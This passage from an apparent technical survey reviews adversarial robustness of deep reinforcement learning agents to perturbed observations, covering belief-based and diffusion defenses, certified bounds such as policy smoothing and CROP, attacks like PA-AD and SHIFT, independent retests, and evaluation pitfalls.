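Even this adversary could be too strong. On Ant, training VALT-SOFT only on perturbed observations made the agent too pessimistic to learn properly. Mixing perturbed and true observations in equal parts generally worked well. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem by using a critic to set the size of each perturbation.

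The retest also casts doubt on WocaR. With PA-AD among the attacks, Liang and colleagues had reported worst returns of 4,269 on HalfCheetah and 3,164 on Ant, but the retest found 1,566 and −637. On Walker, the retest found a higher worst return than the original, 3,791 against 2,722. Each team trained its own agents and attackers, and the comparison does not show which of these differences affected the results. An attempt to build WocaR into SAC also gave inconsistent results.

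### Agents that plan

MuZero converts each observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network, and then uses a learned model to search through possible futures from that state. A false observation can therefore spoil the whole search by starting it from the wrong state.

*RobustZero* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to produce a consistent hidden state before and after a perturbation. It uses contrastive learning, which generally pulls the encodings of matching inputs together and pushes those of different inputs apart. A second mechanism adjusts the training so that the agent can handle both random and worst-case perturbations. The team tested the method in 12 environments, including three for energy systems, three for transportation and four MuJoCo tasks, and found that it could outperform earlier defenses. Making the hidden state consistent resembles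 a smoothness penalty. It helps when the network encodes its input incorrectly, but doesn't directly help when a plan leaves no room for error.

### Inferring the true state

An LSTM policy may learn to work out where it really is, but nothing in ATLA's training explicitly requires this. Belief-based defenses make it a separate step. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set $M_t$ of all the states that the agent could be in. After action $a_t$ and a new observation $\hat s_{t+1}$, the set becomes

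$$M_{t+1}=\{s':P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\}\cap B_\epsilon(\hat s_{t+1}),$$

where $B_\epsilon(\hat s_{t+1})$ contains the states within the budget of the observation.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of numbered cells, and each reading of its position can be off by up to two cells. A reading of 5 means the agent is in cells 3 to 7. After one step to the right, it must be in cells 4 to 8. If the next reading is 8, that reading alone would allow cells 6 to 10. Together, the two readings leave only cells 6 to 8.

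The agent then takes the action with the best worst-case value over the set:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_t}Q(s,a).$$

If there is a pit in cell 10, an agent that relies only on the last reading cannot safely take another step, because it might be in cell 9. The agent with a memory can take the step because its history rules out cell 9.

Exact sets are impractical when states are long lists of numbers. For such tasks, Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent belief network to produce several guesses of the true state from past observations and actions. They tested it in a gridworld with continuous positions, where the agent must find gold and avoid a bomb. Under PGD attacks with a large budget, ordinary DQN averaged −53, SA-DQN −100 and the belief-based agent 176. Choosing the worst case over random nearby states, without the belief network, gave −71. Using a single guess of the true state, without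 planning for the worst case, gave 46. Each average covers only ten episodes, and the single-guess result had a standard deviation of 134, but the full method's lead is large.

For Atari games, the new agent uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model was trained on ordinary game screens, so it can turn a perturbed image back into a plausible one. On Pong, with changes of up to 15 brightness levels, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN both scored about −21 under PGD attacks, while the new agent scored 19.7 after training with changes of only one level. Nearly all of this robustness came from cleaning the image. Under the strongest attack in the study, the agent scored 18.8 with cleaning alone, 19.3 with cleaning and pessimism, and −21 with pessimism alone.

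Cleaning works because noise on individual pixels almost never produces a screen that could occur in the game. But a robot's tilt reading that is wrong by 3 degrees is still plausible, so only the history can reveal the error.

The agent needs an unperturbed environment to train in, and a diffusion model slows its decisions, although a faster model gave similar scores. Pessimism also reduces the agent's return. Sun and Zheng bound this loss relative to the best policy without an adversary, but the bound is weak because it contains the factor $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,900 for $\gamma=0.99$.

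*Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also predicts a belief about the true state. It uses that belief to estimate the error that the adversary causes, and trains DQN and PPO agents to reduce this estimate, rather than plan for the worst state in a set, while keeping the expected return high.

An adversary could target the belief itself by choosing a series of small, consistent errors that gradually lead the agent to a wrong conclusion about where it is. Sun and Zheng leave designing such an attack as an open problem, so their results do not show how well the belief would withstand one.

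## Proofs that hold against every attack within a budget

Testing an agent against every known attack gives only an upper limit on its worst-case return, since a stronger attack may reduce the return further. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change an action or push the return below a stated bound, so it provides a lower limit.

### Bounding the action values of a small network

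Bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation behind convex relaxation, can certify a single action. Suppose a network reads two numbers, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$, and chooses between left and right. Its hidden layer computes

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2),$$

and its action values are $Q(\text{left})=2h_1+h_2$ and $Q(\text{right})=h_1+2h_2$. Without an attack these are 3.5 and 2.5, so the agent goes left. If an adversary can change each observed number by up to 0.1, the ranges are:

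1. $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. $h_1$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and $h_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. $Q(\text{left})$ lies between 2.9 and 4.1, and $Q(\text{right})$ between 1.9 and 3.1.

The last two ranges overlap, so they do not rule out a change of action. However, left is worth 2.9 only when both hidden values are at their lowest, and right is worth 3.1 only when both are at their highest, so these two extremes cannot occur together. A tighter check bounds left's value minus right's. This difference equals $h_1-h_2$, which is at least $1.3-0.7=0.6$, so the agent goes left whatever the adversary shows it within the budget. With more actions, the top action's lead over each of the others must have a positive lower bound.

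Even this bound is loose, because it doesn't account for $h_1$ and $h_2$ depending on the same inputs. The true minimum difference is 0.8. The check succeeds only for budgets below 0.25, although no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the action. Tighter methods track more of these dependencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, simple interval bounds take about twice as much computation as running the network, while the most precise methods can be orders of magnitude slower.

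A certificate that the agent will go left doesn't prove that left is a good choice. CARRL, an earlier defense, calculates a lower bound on each action's value while the agent runs and picks the action with the highest bound. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee covers only the network's value estimates, not the reward the agent receives.

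### Certified actions in Atari games

The action certification rate is the share of actions in the test episodes that provably stay the same under every perturbation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues measured it over 50 episodes per game, allowing each pixel to change by up to one brightness level. The table compares the two versions of SA-DQN, which differ in how they search for the worst observation during training.

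| Game | PGD version: attacked score | PGD version: certified actions | Convex version: attacked score | Convex version: certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0% | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0% | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 0% | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0% | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In Pong, both agents kept a perfect score under attack, but the proof covers all of the convex agent's actions and none of the other agent's. A certification rate of zero does not mean that a successful attack exists. Convex training teaches the network to keep the calculated bounds tight, and the certificate uses the same kind of bounds. This training took more than three times as long as ordinary DQN training.

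In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, yet attacks with 50 gradient steps did not lower the score. The uncertified actions may be safe, or the attacks may have been too weak.

### Why certified actions rarely give a certified return

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the adversary cannot change the episode, so the return is certified too. This was true of the tested Pong episodes, but it does not extend to untested starting conditions.

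A single uncertified action can undo the guarantee. If the adversary changes that action, the agent may reach a state that the original episode never visited, and the certificates for the original later states no longer help. To find the worst return, a researcher would have to follow every possible run. With $n$ uncertified steps and $m$ possible actions at each, there are $m^n$ runs. (The published text has $n^m$, with the two numbers swapped.)

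In an episode of 1,000 steps, BankHeist's rate would leave 16 steps uncertified. With two possible actions at each, that makes 65,536 runs. RoadRunner's rate would leave 525 steps uncertified, which makes about $10^{158}$ runs. These counts are too low if the new runs contain additional uncertified steps.

Action certificates can also be stricter than necessary. In Pong, a wrong move usually does little harm while the ball is flying away from the paddle, but it still counts as a failure.

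When actions are continuous, almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so a certificate can only bound how far the action moves. On five tasks, these bounds were a few times smaller for SA-DDPG than for the other DDPG agents. Turning them into a bound on the return would require knowing how the environment responds to each altered action, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave open.

### Adding noise to bound the return

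Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, bounds the return directly and allows individual actions to change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observed number before its policy reads it. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}\le B,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the list of changes at step $t$ and $\|\epsilon_t\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. It can therefore save its budget for the moments that matter most.

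Suppose the noisy agent reaches some target return with probability at least $p$ when there is no attack. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $p=0.9$, the worst case is that success depends on a single noise value staying below $1.28\sigma$. An attack of size $\sigma$ shifts that value by one standard deviation, which lowers the probability of success to 0.61. An attack of size $2\sigma$ lowers it to 0.24.

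To bound the average return when returns cannot be negative, the method has four steps:

1. Run the noisy policy 10,000 times without an attack.
2. For every possible target, find the share of runs that reach it, and subtract a margin for sampling error. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.
3. Use the formula to lower each share.
4. Integrate the lowered shares over all targets.

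Suppose an agent earns at least 50 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.9, with no returns in between. Its average is at least $50\times0.99+50\times0.9=94.5$. When $B=\sigma$, the two probabilities fall to 0.91 and 0.61, so the certified average is about 76, ignoring sampling error.

### An adversary that reacts to earlier steps

The formula comes from image classification, where the adversary perturbs one image once. The proof compares two bell curves of the same shape, one centered on the true image and the other on the perturbed image.

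In an episode, the adversary can watch the agent's first action and infer something about the noise the agent drew. It could then raise the second observation if the first noise value was positive, and lower it otherwise. The second noisy observation would then depend on the first, so the pair would no longer follow a shifted copy of the original bell curve, and the classifier proof would not apply.

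Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in three stages:

1. For any adversary that chooses at random, there is one without randomness that does at least as much harm. The proof therefore only has to cover fixed rules for reacting to the past.
2. Given everything that has happened up to some step, the remaining noise has the same spread in every direction. The worst-case probability then depends on the total size of the remaining perturbation, but not on its direction or timing. The proof can therefore move the last perturbation one step earlier without changing this probability. Repeating this puts the whole budget on one number in the first observation.
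3. At the first step there is no earlier noise to react to. The comparison is again between two identical bell curves, and the original formula holds.

This means that an attacker cannot push the probability below the formula's bound by reacting to the agent, but a real attacker should not necessarily use its whole budget at the start. The bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because there is a one-step game in which an attack reaches it exactly.

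### What the noise costs

The team tested policy smoothing on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. On CartPole and the short Pong game, the certified returns of the smoothed agents were higher than the returns that undefended agents earned under an actual attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certified worst case. The bound may be loose for these tasks, but the attacks may also have been weak, since fresh noise makes the agent's next action hard to control.

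The budgets are small by the standards of earlier sections. Changing all $84\times84$ pixels of a Pong image by one brightness level is a perturbation of size 0.33 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. Over 100 frames, about one round, the total size is 3.3. Even if a noisy agent won 99.9 percent of its rounds, it would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.07, more than the full range from black to white, to guarantee a 50 percent chance of winning under this budget. SA-DQN's action certificates, by contrast, cover this attack in all the tested Pong episodes.

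Bounds also loosen in long games. For a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals, the certificate was vacuous. The formula has to hold even in environments where one early perturbation affects every later reward, but the rounds of Pong are nearly independent. Suppose an agent wins each of 25 rounds with probability 0.9, and an adversary attacks each round with a perturbation of size $0.5\sigma$. If the rounds were fully independent, the agent would still win each with probability at least 0.78. But for the total budget of $2.5\sigma$, the episode formula guarantees a win probability of only 0.11 per round.

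Smoothing adds almost no computation to each decision, but certification needs many episodes. At the reported speeds, 10,000 episodes take about an hour for the short Pong game and 11 to 13 hours for the full one.

### CROP: certifying actions, returns and whole trees of runs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also use Gaussian noise, but they limit the perturbation at each step to a size of $\epsilon$. Their first certificate covers single actions. The agent averages its estimated action values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no perturbation smaller than

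$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr]$$

can change the action. With $\sigma=0.1$ and averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this radius is 0.029. More noise makes the averages less sensitive to the observation but also brings them closer together, so the largest radius comes from an intermediate amount.

A second certificate covers the return of an agent that adds noise once per step, as in policy smoothing. Over $H$ steps, the total perturbation can reach $\epsilon\sqrt H$. The median return under attack is at least the $\Phi(-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma)$ quantile of the return without an attack. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this is the 16th percentile for 100 steps, the 2nd for 400, and about the 0.1th for 900. The proof assumes the perturbations are fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound for an adversary that reacts. A similar bound on the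 average return was much looser in the tests.

The third certificate handles the growing number of possible runs by calculating which actions an adversary could trigger in each state, following all of them, and recording the lowest return. It starts with a budget of zero and raises it to each level at which another action becomes possible. The result applies to the worst run rather than an average, but the environment must be deterministic. Wu and colleagues limit the number of runs by discarding unpromising branches and reusing earlier results, although the search can still grow very quickly.

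CROP certified agents trained with nine methods. RADIAL-DQN had the largest certified radii on Freeway, and the convex version of SA-DQN had the largest on Pong. Freeway agents could tolerate noise with $\sigma$ up to 1, whereas Pong agents generally needed $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03. With the tree search, Pong agents had useful bounds only for small budgets. For the more robust agents, the certified return often equaled the return under a PGD attack, so the bound was exact in those cases. Some agents with the same return under attack had very different certificates.

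### Certified bounds for risk-averse agents

A policy with a certified average return can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) therefore certifies exponential utility, which penalizes low returns more heavily. It does not cover CVaR. It extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which bounds the average return by solving an optimization problem.

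Each attack on a noisy agent produces some probability distribution over runs. The method replaces these distributions with a larger set that is easier to search, containing every distribution within a certain distance of the unattacked one. If the absolute changes to the observations add up to at most $\epsilon$, the required total variation distance is

$$2\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Bigr)-1.$$

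Duality then reduces the search to two numbers. Any values give a valid bound, so the method uses a small sample of runs to set them and a larger sample to estimate the bound with 99 percent confidence.

In the earlier example, the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With a risk aversion of $\beta=0.2$, its exponential utility is 7.5. For $\epsilon=\sigma$, the distance is 0.38. The distance alone would let the adversary lower the probability of a 10 to 0.52, so the certified utility is 3.0. Kumar and colleagues' formula shows that the probability stays at 0.61 or more, which gives a tighter bound of 3.8. Li and colleagues use a different distance for budgets based on the sum of squares.

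They assume that the adversary perturbs only the initial state, which would be a serious restriction on its own because a real sensor can fail at any time. But for Gaussian noise and these two kinds of budget, Kumar and colleagues prove that spreading the perturbation over later steps cannot weaken the guarantee.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different levels of risk aversion on CartPole, a lunar lander and a machine that wears out, then compared the policies' certified bounds on average return and exponential utility. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets. On the lander, the bounds on average return rose as $\beta$ increased from 0.3 to 0.7, then fell at 0.8. Each curve shows only one trained policy, so this drop could partly be due to chance, although the other two tasks showed a similar pattern.

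The budgets on the lander also went up to 1, far more than noise of 0.05 can mask. At a budget of 0.2, the total variation distance is already 0.95, so the bound depends almost entirely on the worst returns, which risk-averse training aims to improve.

The machine task suggests another reason for the gains. A repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a false reading is less likely to make the agent delay a needed repair. An agent that is too risk-averse repairs a machine still in good condition, and the unnecessary costs lower the certified bound.

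## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

Most robust agents have no useful certificate, so the evidence for their robustness comes from the attacks researchers have tried. Stronger attacks usually hurt undefended agents too, so a fair measure of a defense is how much more reward a defended agent gets than an undefended one when each faces the strongest attack tried against it. This lead can persist or shrink when better attacks appear at the same perturbation budget, and it can vanish when an attack falls outside the threat model.

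### From robust Sarsa to a learned adversary

SA-PPO, the version of PPO with a smoothness penalty, has the longest record against stronger attacks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, its designers replaced the robust Sarsa attack with a learned adversary and kept the attack budgets the same. SA-PPO's return fell from 3,808 to 2,908 on Walker, from 3,412 to 2,511 on Ant, and from 3,283 to 3,028 on HalfCheetah. Its return still exceeded that of undefended PPO by at least 1,800 on each of these tasks, but by only 440 on Hopper.

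Earlier adversarial training based on the critic attack was much less robust. On Hopper, the resulting agent earned 2,755 without an attack but only 291 under the strongest one, less than half of undefended PPO's 636. It also did worse than PPO on Walker and only 200 points better on Ant. Its gain was larger on HalfCheetah, where it earned 447 compared with PPO's −660.

Controllers trained to respect safety limits show a similar weakness. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack that fits its models to 20 recorded episodes and does not need access to the controller's network. Under random perturbations on the CarCircle task, an undefended controller had a safety cost of 48 per episode, while adversarially trained controllers had costs between 0.1 and 15. Under the new attack, the adversarially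 trained controllers' costs rose to between 65 and 72, and three versions of the smoothness penalty had costs of 0.8, 31.3 and 56.1. The type of defense is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular controller will resist.

### Learning only the direction of the attack

The learned adversary has to choose a change to every observed number. On Ant, that means 111 numbers at each step, although the agent's action consists of only eight. PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues that lowered a Pong agent to the minimum score, searches the smaller space:

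1. A network called the director reads the true state and picks a target action $\hat a$.
2. A separate calculation, called the actor, looks for the observation within the budget that brings the agent's action closest to the target:

$$\min_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|.$$

3. The agent acts on this false observation. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.

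If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to learn the direction.

In practice the actor is approximate. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes it as a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step, moving each observed number up or down by the full perturbation budget.

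Sun and colleagues attacked the SA-PPO and ATLA agents from the earlier study at the same budgets. They also trained new agents with a method called PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker. In each cell of the table, the first number is the lowest return under the older attacks and the second is the return under PA-AD. The ATLA agents include memory and the smoothness penalty.

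| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 / 160 | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker | 1,086 / 804 | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,239 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 / −356 | 3,028 / 2,512 | 4,806 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | −872 / −2,580 | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

The PA-AD attack removed 94 percent of ATLA's remaining return on Ant and made the SA-PPO agent run backwards. On Walker, it cut ATLA's lead over undefended PPO from 2,153 points to 420, and SA-PPO's from 1,822 to 238. But on HalfCheetah, both defended agents stayed more than 3,000 points ahead of undefended PPO.

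Retraining against PA-AD produced agents, called PA-ATLA, whose lowest return was higher than ATLA's on every task, by the widest margin on Ant. On Hopper, however, the older learned adversary lowered PA-ATLA's return more than PA-AD did, so the agent may have partly specialized in resisting the attack it trained with.

### Retests with new agents

These results are for individual agents, and another agent trained in the same way may have different weaknesses. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained their own agents and attacked them with both the older learned adversary and PA-AD. Nakanishi and colleagues did the same in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. The table compares SA-PPO's lead over ordinary PPO in these tests with its lead in the two 2021 studies.

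| Task | 2021, without PA-AD | 2021, with PA-AD | Li and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 440 | 696 | 1,207 | 657 |
| Walker | 1,822 | 238 | 661 | −259 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,688 | 3,172 | 1,656 | 2,967 |
| Ant | 3,383 | 1,284 | 5,462 | 3,600 |

The lead persisted on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant in every test. SA-PPO did not collapse again on Ant, where its worst returns in the two retests were 2,355 and 3,196. On Walker, the lead shrank, and in one retest it disappeared.

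The Walker result depended on how the adversary learned. Nakanishi and colleagues' SA-PPO agent earned a return of 4,323 without an attack and about 4,000 against adversaries trained with PPO. Adversaries trained with SAC, with the same budget and goal, lowered its return to less than 300. The standard deviation under these attacks was about 900 over 20 episodes, roughly what 19 early falls and one nearly normal run would produce. Testing the agent only against PPO-trained adversaries would have made it look very robust.

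No single attack was the most harmful to every agent. The study tested 20 PPO agents, one for each combination of five training methods and four tasks. The most harmful attack was an adversary trained with SAC for nine agents, an adversary trained with PPO for another nine, and robust Sarsa for the remaining two.

ATLA and PA-ATLA still did better than ordinary PPO on all four tasks, but PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, no longer looked better than ATLA. Its worst returns were lower than ATLA's on Hopper (1,020), Walker (1,625) and HalfCheetah (3,235), and higher only on Ant (2,700 compared with 2,408). For WocaR on Ant, Li and colleagues measured a worst return of 1,830, whereas Nakanishi and colleagues measured −637.

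Robust training also helps less when disturbances are more severe. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 disturbances, grouped into four levels of severity. Returns were rescaled so that 0 and 100 matched fixed reference returns on each task. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. The disturbances included more than false observations, so the comparison measures general resistance more than the worst case under one budget.

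### Errors that change slowly

Real disturbances rarely flip between extremes from one step to the next, as an ordinary adversary's can. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limit both the perturbation $p_t$ and its change between steps:

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$. If a tilt reading can be off by up to 3 degrees, its error can change by at most 0.6 degrees per step, so the error needs at least ten steps to go from one limit to the other.

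Adding the second limit should never make the best attack stronger, because every attack that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first. But in attacks on WocaR agents, loosening the second limit raised the agents' returns. The ordinary learned adversaries had therefore missed stronger attacks within their own budget, probably because reinforcement learning finds a harmful attack more easily when it has fewer attacks to search through. Tests that relied on these adversaries overstated WocaR's robustness.

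The paper also introduces a defense called GRAD, which maintains a growing collection of agents and adversaries:

1. Measure the return of every agent against every adversary.
2. Find a mixture of agents and a mixture of adversaries that are best replies to each other.
3. Train a new agent against the adversary mixture and a new adversary against the agent mixture, then add both to the collection.

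Repeatedly adding new policies addresses the cycles that can occur in RARL. For episodes of limited length with finitely many actions, this process reaches an approximate equilibrium if each new policy is close to a best reply. In the worst case, it may first have to add every deterministic policy.

GRAD's average return under temporally coupled attacks on observations was 45 percent higher than the strongest alternative's. The next table covers a variant that applies the second limit to the average perturbation over the past ten steps.

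| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

The older defenses kept most of their performance here. PA-ATLA's returns were 4 to 10 percent lower than its 2021 returns under ordinary PA-AD. On Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant, WocaR's returns were within 4 percent of the worst returns its designers reported. These comparisons are rough because the studies may have used different agents.

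GRAD's advantage may come partly from its training rather than its game-theoretic design. Its agents trained against temporally coupled attacks, and they trained for 10 or 20 million steps, compared with 2 or 10 million for the ATLA baselines. The reported results are medians of ten agents per method, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the advantage.

### False images that look real

Limits on pixel changes rule out attacks that change what an image shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) presented SHIFT, an attack without such a limit. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, trained on ordinary play, to generate the next image from recent history. As the model removes noise, SHIFT steers the image toward one that would make the agent choose a bad action in the true state. A second network then pulls the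 result back toward images that look normal.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues the true history with altered details, for example by erasing a pedestrian from a driving agent's view. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen. It can show a car past the crosswalk when the real car is still approaching.

Diffusion-based defenses had seemed very robust to noise. Sun and Zheng's DP-DQN, which cleans each image before acting, scored 19.7 on Pong under PGD attacks of 15 brightness levels. SHIFT-O lowered its score to −20.6 and SHIFT-I to −21. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PA-AD at 15 levels and 28.5 under the temporally coupled version of that attack, but only 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT's images contain very little visible noise for the cleaning to remove. SHIFT-I also comes close to the attack on an agent's beliefs that Sun and Zheng left as an open problem.

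The table gives average scores over ten runs when the attack covers every frame. The first number in each cell is for SHIFT-O and the second is for SHIFT-I. DMBP also uses a diffusion model to recover the true state. AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
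| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Under SHIFT-I, no defended agent clearly beat ordinary DQN on Pong or AirSim. Under SHIFT-O, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN did worse than DQN on AirSim. On Freeway, most defended agents still outscored DQN, but by a smaller margin, and all of them scored well below the normal score of 34.

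The share of actions an attack changes does not reliably predict how much the score falls. Rotating the Freeway screen by one degree changed 27 percent of DP-DQN's actions, and DP-DQN scored 27.2. SHIFT-O changed 23 percent of its actions but lowered the score to 21.8.

These failures are consistent with earlier results for small pixel changes. SA-DQN's certificates on Pong, for example, still hold for changes of one brightness level. Better training alone could not solve the problem, because an agent cannot brake for a pedestrian missing from its only source of information. A second, independent sensor could help, and even one true image could expose SHIFT-I's imaginary sequence. SHIFT assumes a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defenses, has a copy of the environment and sees the true state at every step.

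### How weak tests inflate results

A defense can stop an attack from finding harmful observations even though they still exist. Suppose an agent rounds each observed number to the nearest tenth before acting. Tiny changes to a reading of 0.34 then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. Yet changing the reading to 0.36 raises the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4 and may change the action. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients. They can check for it by using attacks that need no gradients, such as the older learned adversary, or by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculate the attack.

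Averaging over attacks can also hide a failure, because an attacker would choose the most damaging one. Sun and colleagues' 2021 table ranks agents by their average return under five attacks, including random noise. SA-PPO averages 2,855 on Ant by this measure, although PA-AD lowers its return to −1,296.

Choosing the best training run also inflates results. Suppose a method produces agents whose returns under attack follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 500. The best of ten agents will then average about 2,270. Choosing the most harmful of many attacks has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. If ten attacks are equally strong and each is tested on 20 episodes whose returns have a standard deviation of 900, the lowest average will typically be about 300 points too low. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting the attack on one set of episodes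 and measuring the return on another.

A recent defense for simulated driving illustrates several of these problems. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) passes each observation through three filters and averages the results. One filter adds random noise. Another is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the observation and rebuilds it. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main patterns of variation. The driving policy needs no retraining.

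The table gives the average reward and then the collision rate over 100 episodes.

| Condition | Highway | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 30.63 / 0.03 | 11.93 / 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defense | 5.87 / 0.50 | 2.90 / 0.69 |
| FGSM, best single filter by reward | 7.15 / 0.26 | 8.07 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, all three filters | 18.38 / 0.09 | 11.49 / 0.02 |

The improvement is large, but the test is weak. FGSM chooses each perturbation without considering later steps, and the researchers calculated its single gradient step for the bare policy and applied the filters afterwards, so the attack was not adapted to the defense. An attacker who knew about the filters could calculate the gradient through all of them, since PCA and the autoencoder have usable gradients and averaging over many draws would deal with the random noise. The noise filter also does not remove the perturbation, so a third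 of it would remain in the average even if the other two filters removed it completely.

Mohan and colleagues do not state the perturbation size or report results for several independently trained policies. They hypothesize that the filters complement each other, but do not otherwise explain why the combination does so much better on the highway than any single filter. They leave PGD and black-box attacks to future work. Their results show that the filters disrupt a one-step attack designed for an unprotected agent, which is much weaker evidence than SA-PPO's lead on HalfCheetah after four rounds of testing with learned adversaries.

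## What robustness costs in ordinary performance

Robust training can lower the nominal return, use more computation and experience, and require more runs to find good settings. These drawbacks partly trade off against each other, because an agent that trains for longer may recover some of the lost return.

### Nominal returns of robust agents

The table gives nominal returns from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, with the change from PPO in brackets.

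| Task | PPO | PPO with LSTM | SA-PPO | ATLA without memory | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,609 (−21%) | 3,632 (−49%) | 5,417 (−24%) | 6,157 (−13%) |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,696 (0%) | 4,292 (−25%) | 4,894 (−14%) | 5,359 (−6%) |
| Walker | 4,472 | 2,785 (−38%) | 4,487 (0%) | 3,138 (−30%) | 3,842 (−14%) |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,060 (−3%) | 3,705 (+17%) | 2,559 (−19%) | 3,291 (+4%) |

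In one study, SA-PPO lost almost half of PPO's return on HalfCheetah and a quarter on Ant. The full version of ATLA lost much less on both tasks and was more robust than SA-PPO, so losses as large as SA-PPO's were not necessary for robustness.

Differences of a few percent mean little here, because each figure comes from the agent with median robustness, whose nominal return may not be typical. Returns also fluctuated during training. On Hopper, the full ATLA agent's return was 3,440 after 20 percent of training, 1,161 after 40 percent and 3,569 after 80 percent.

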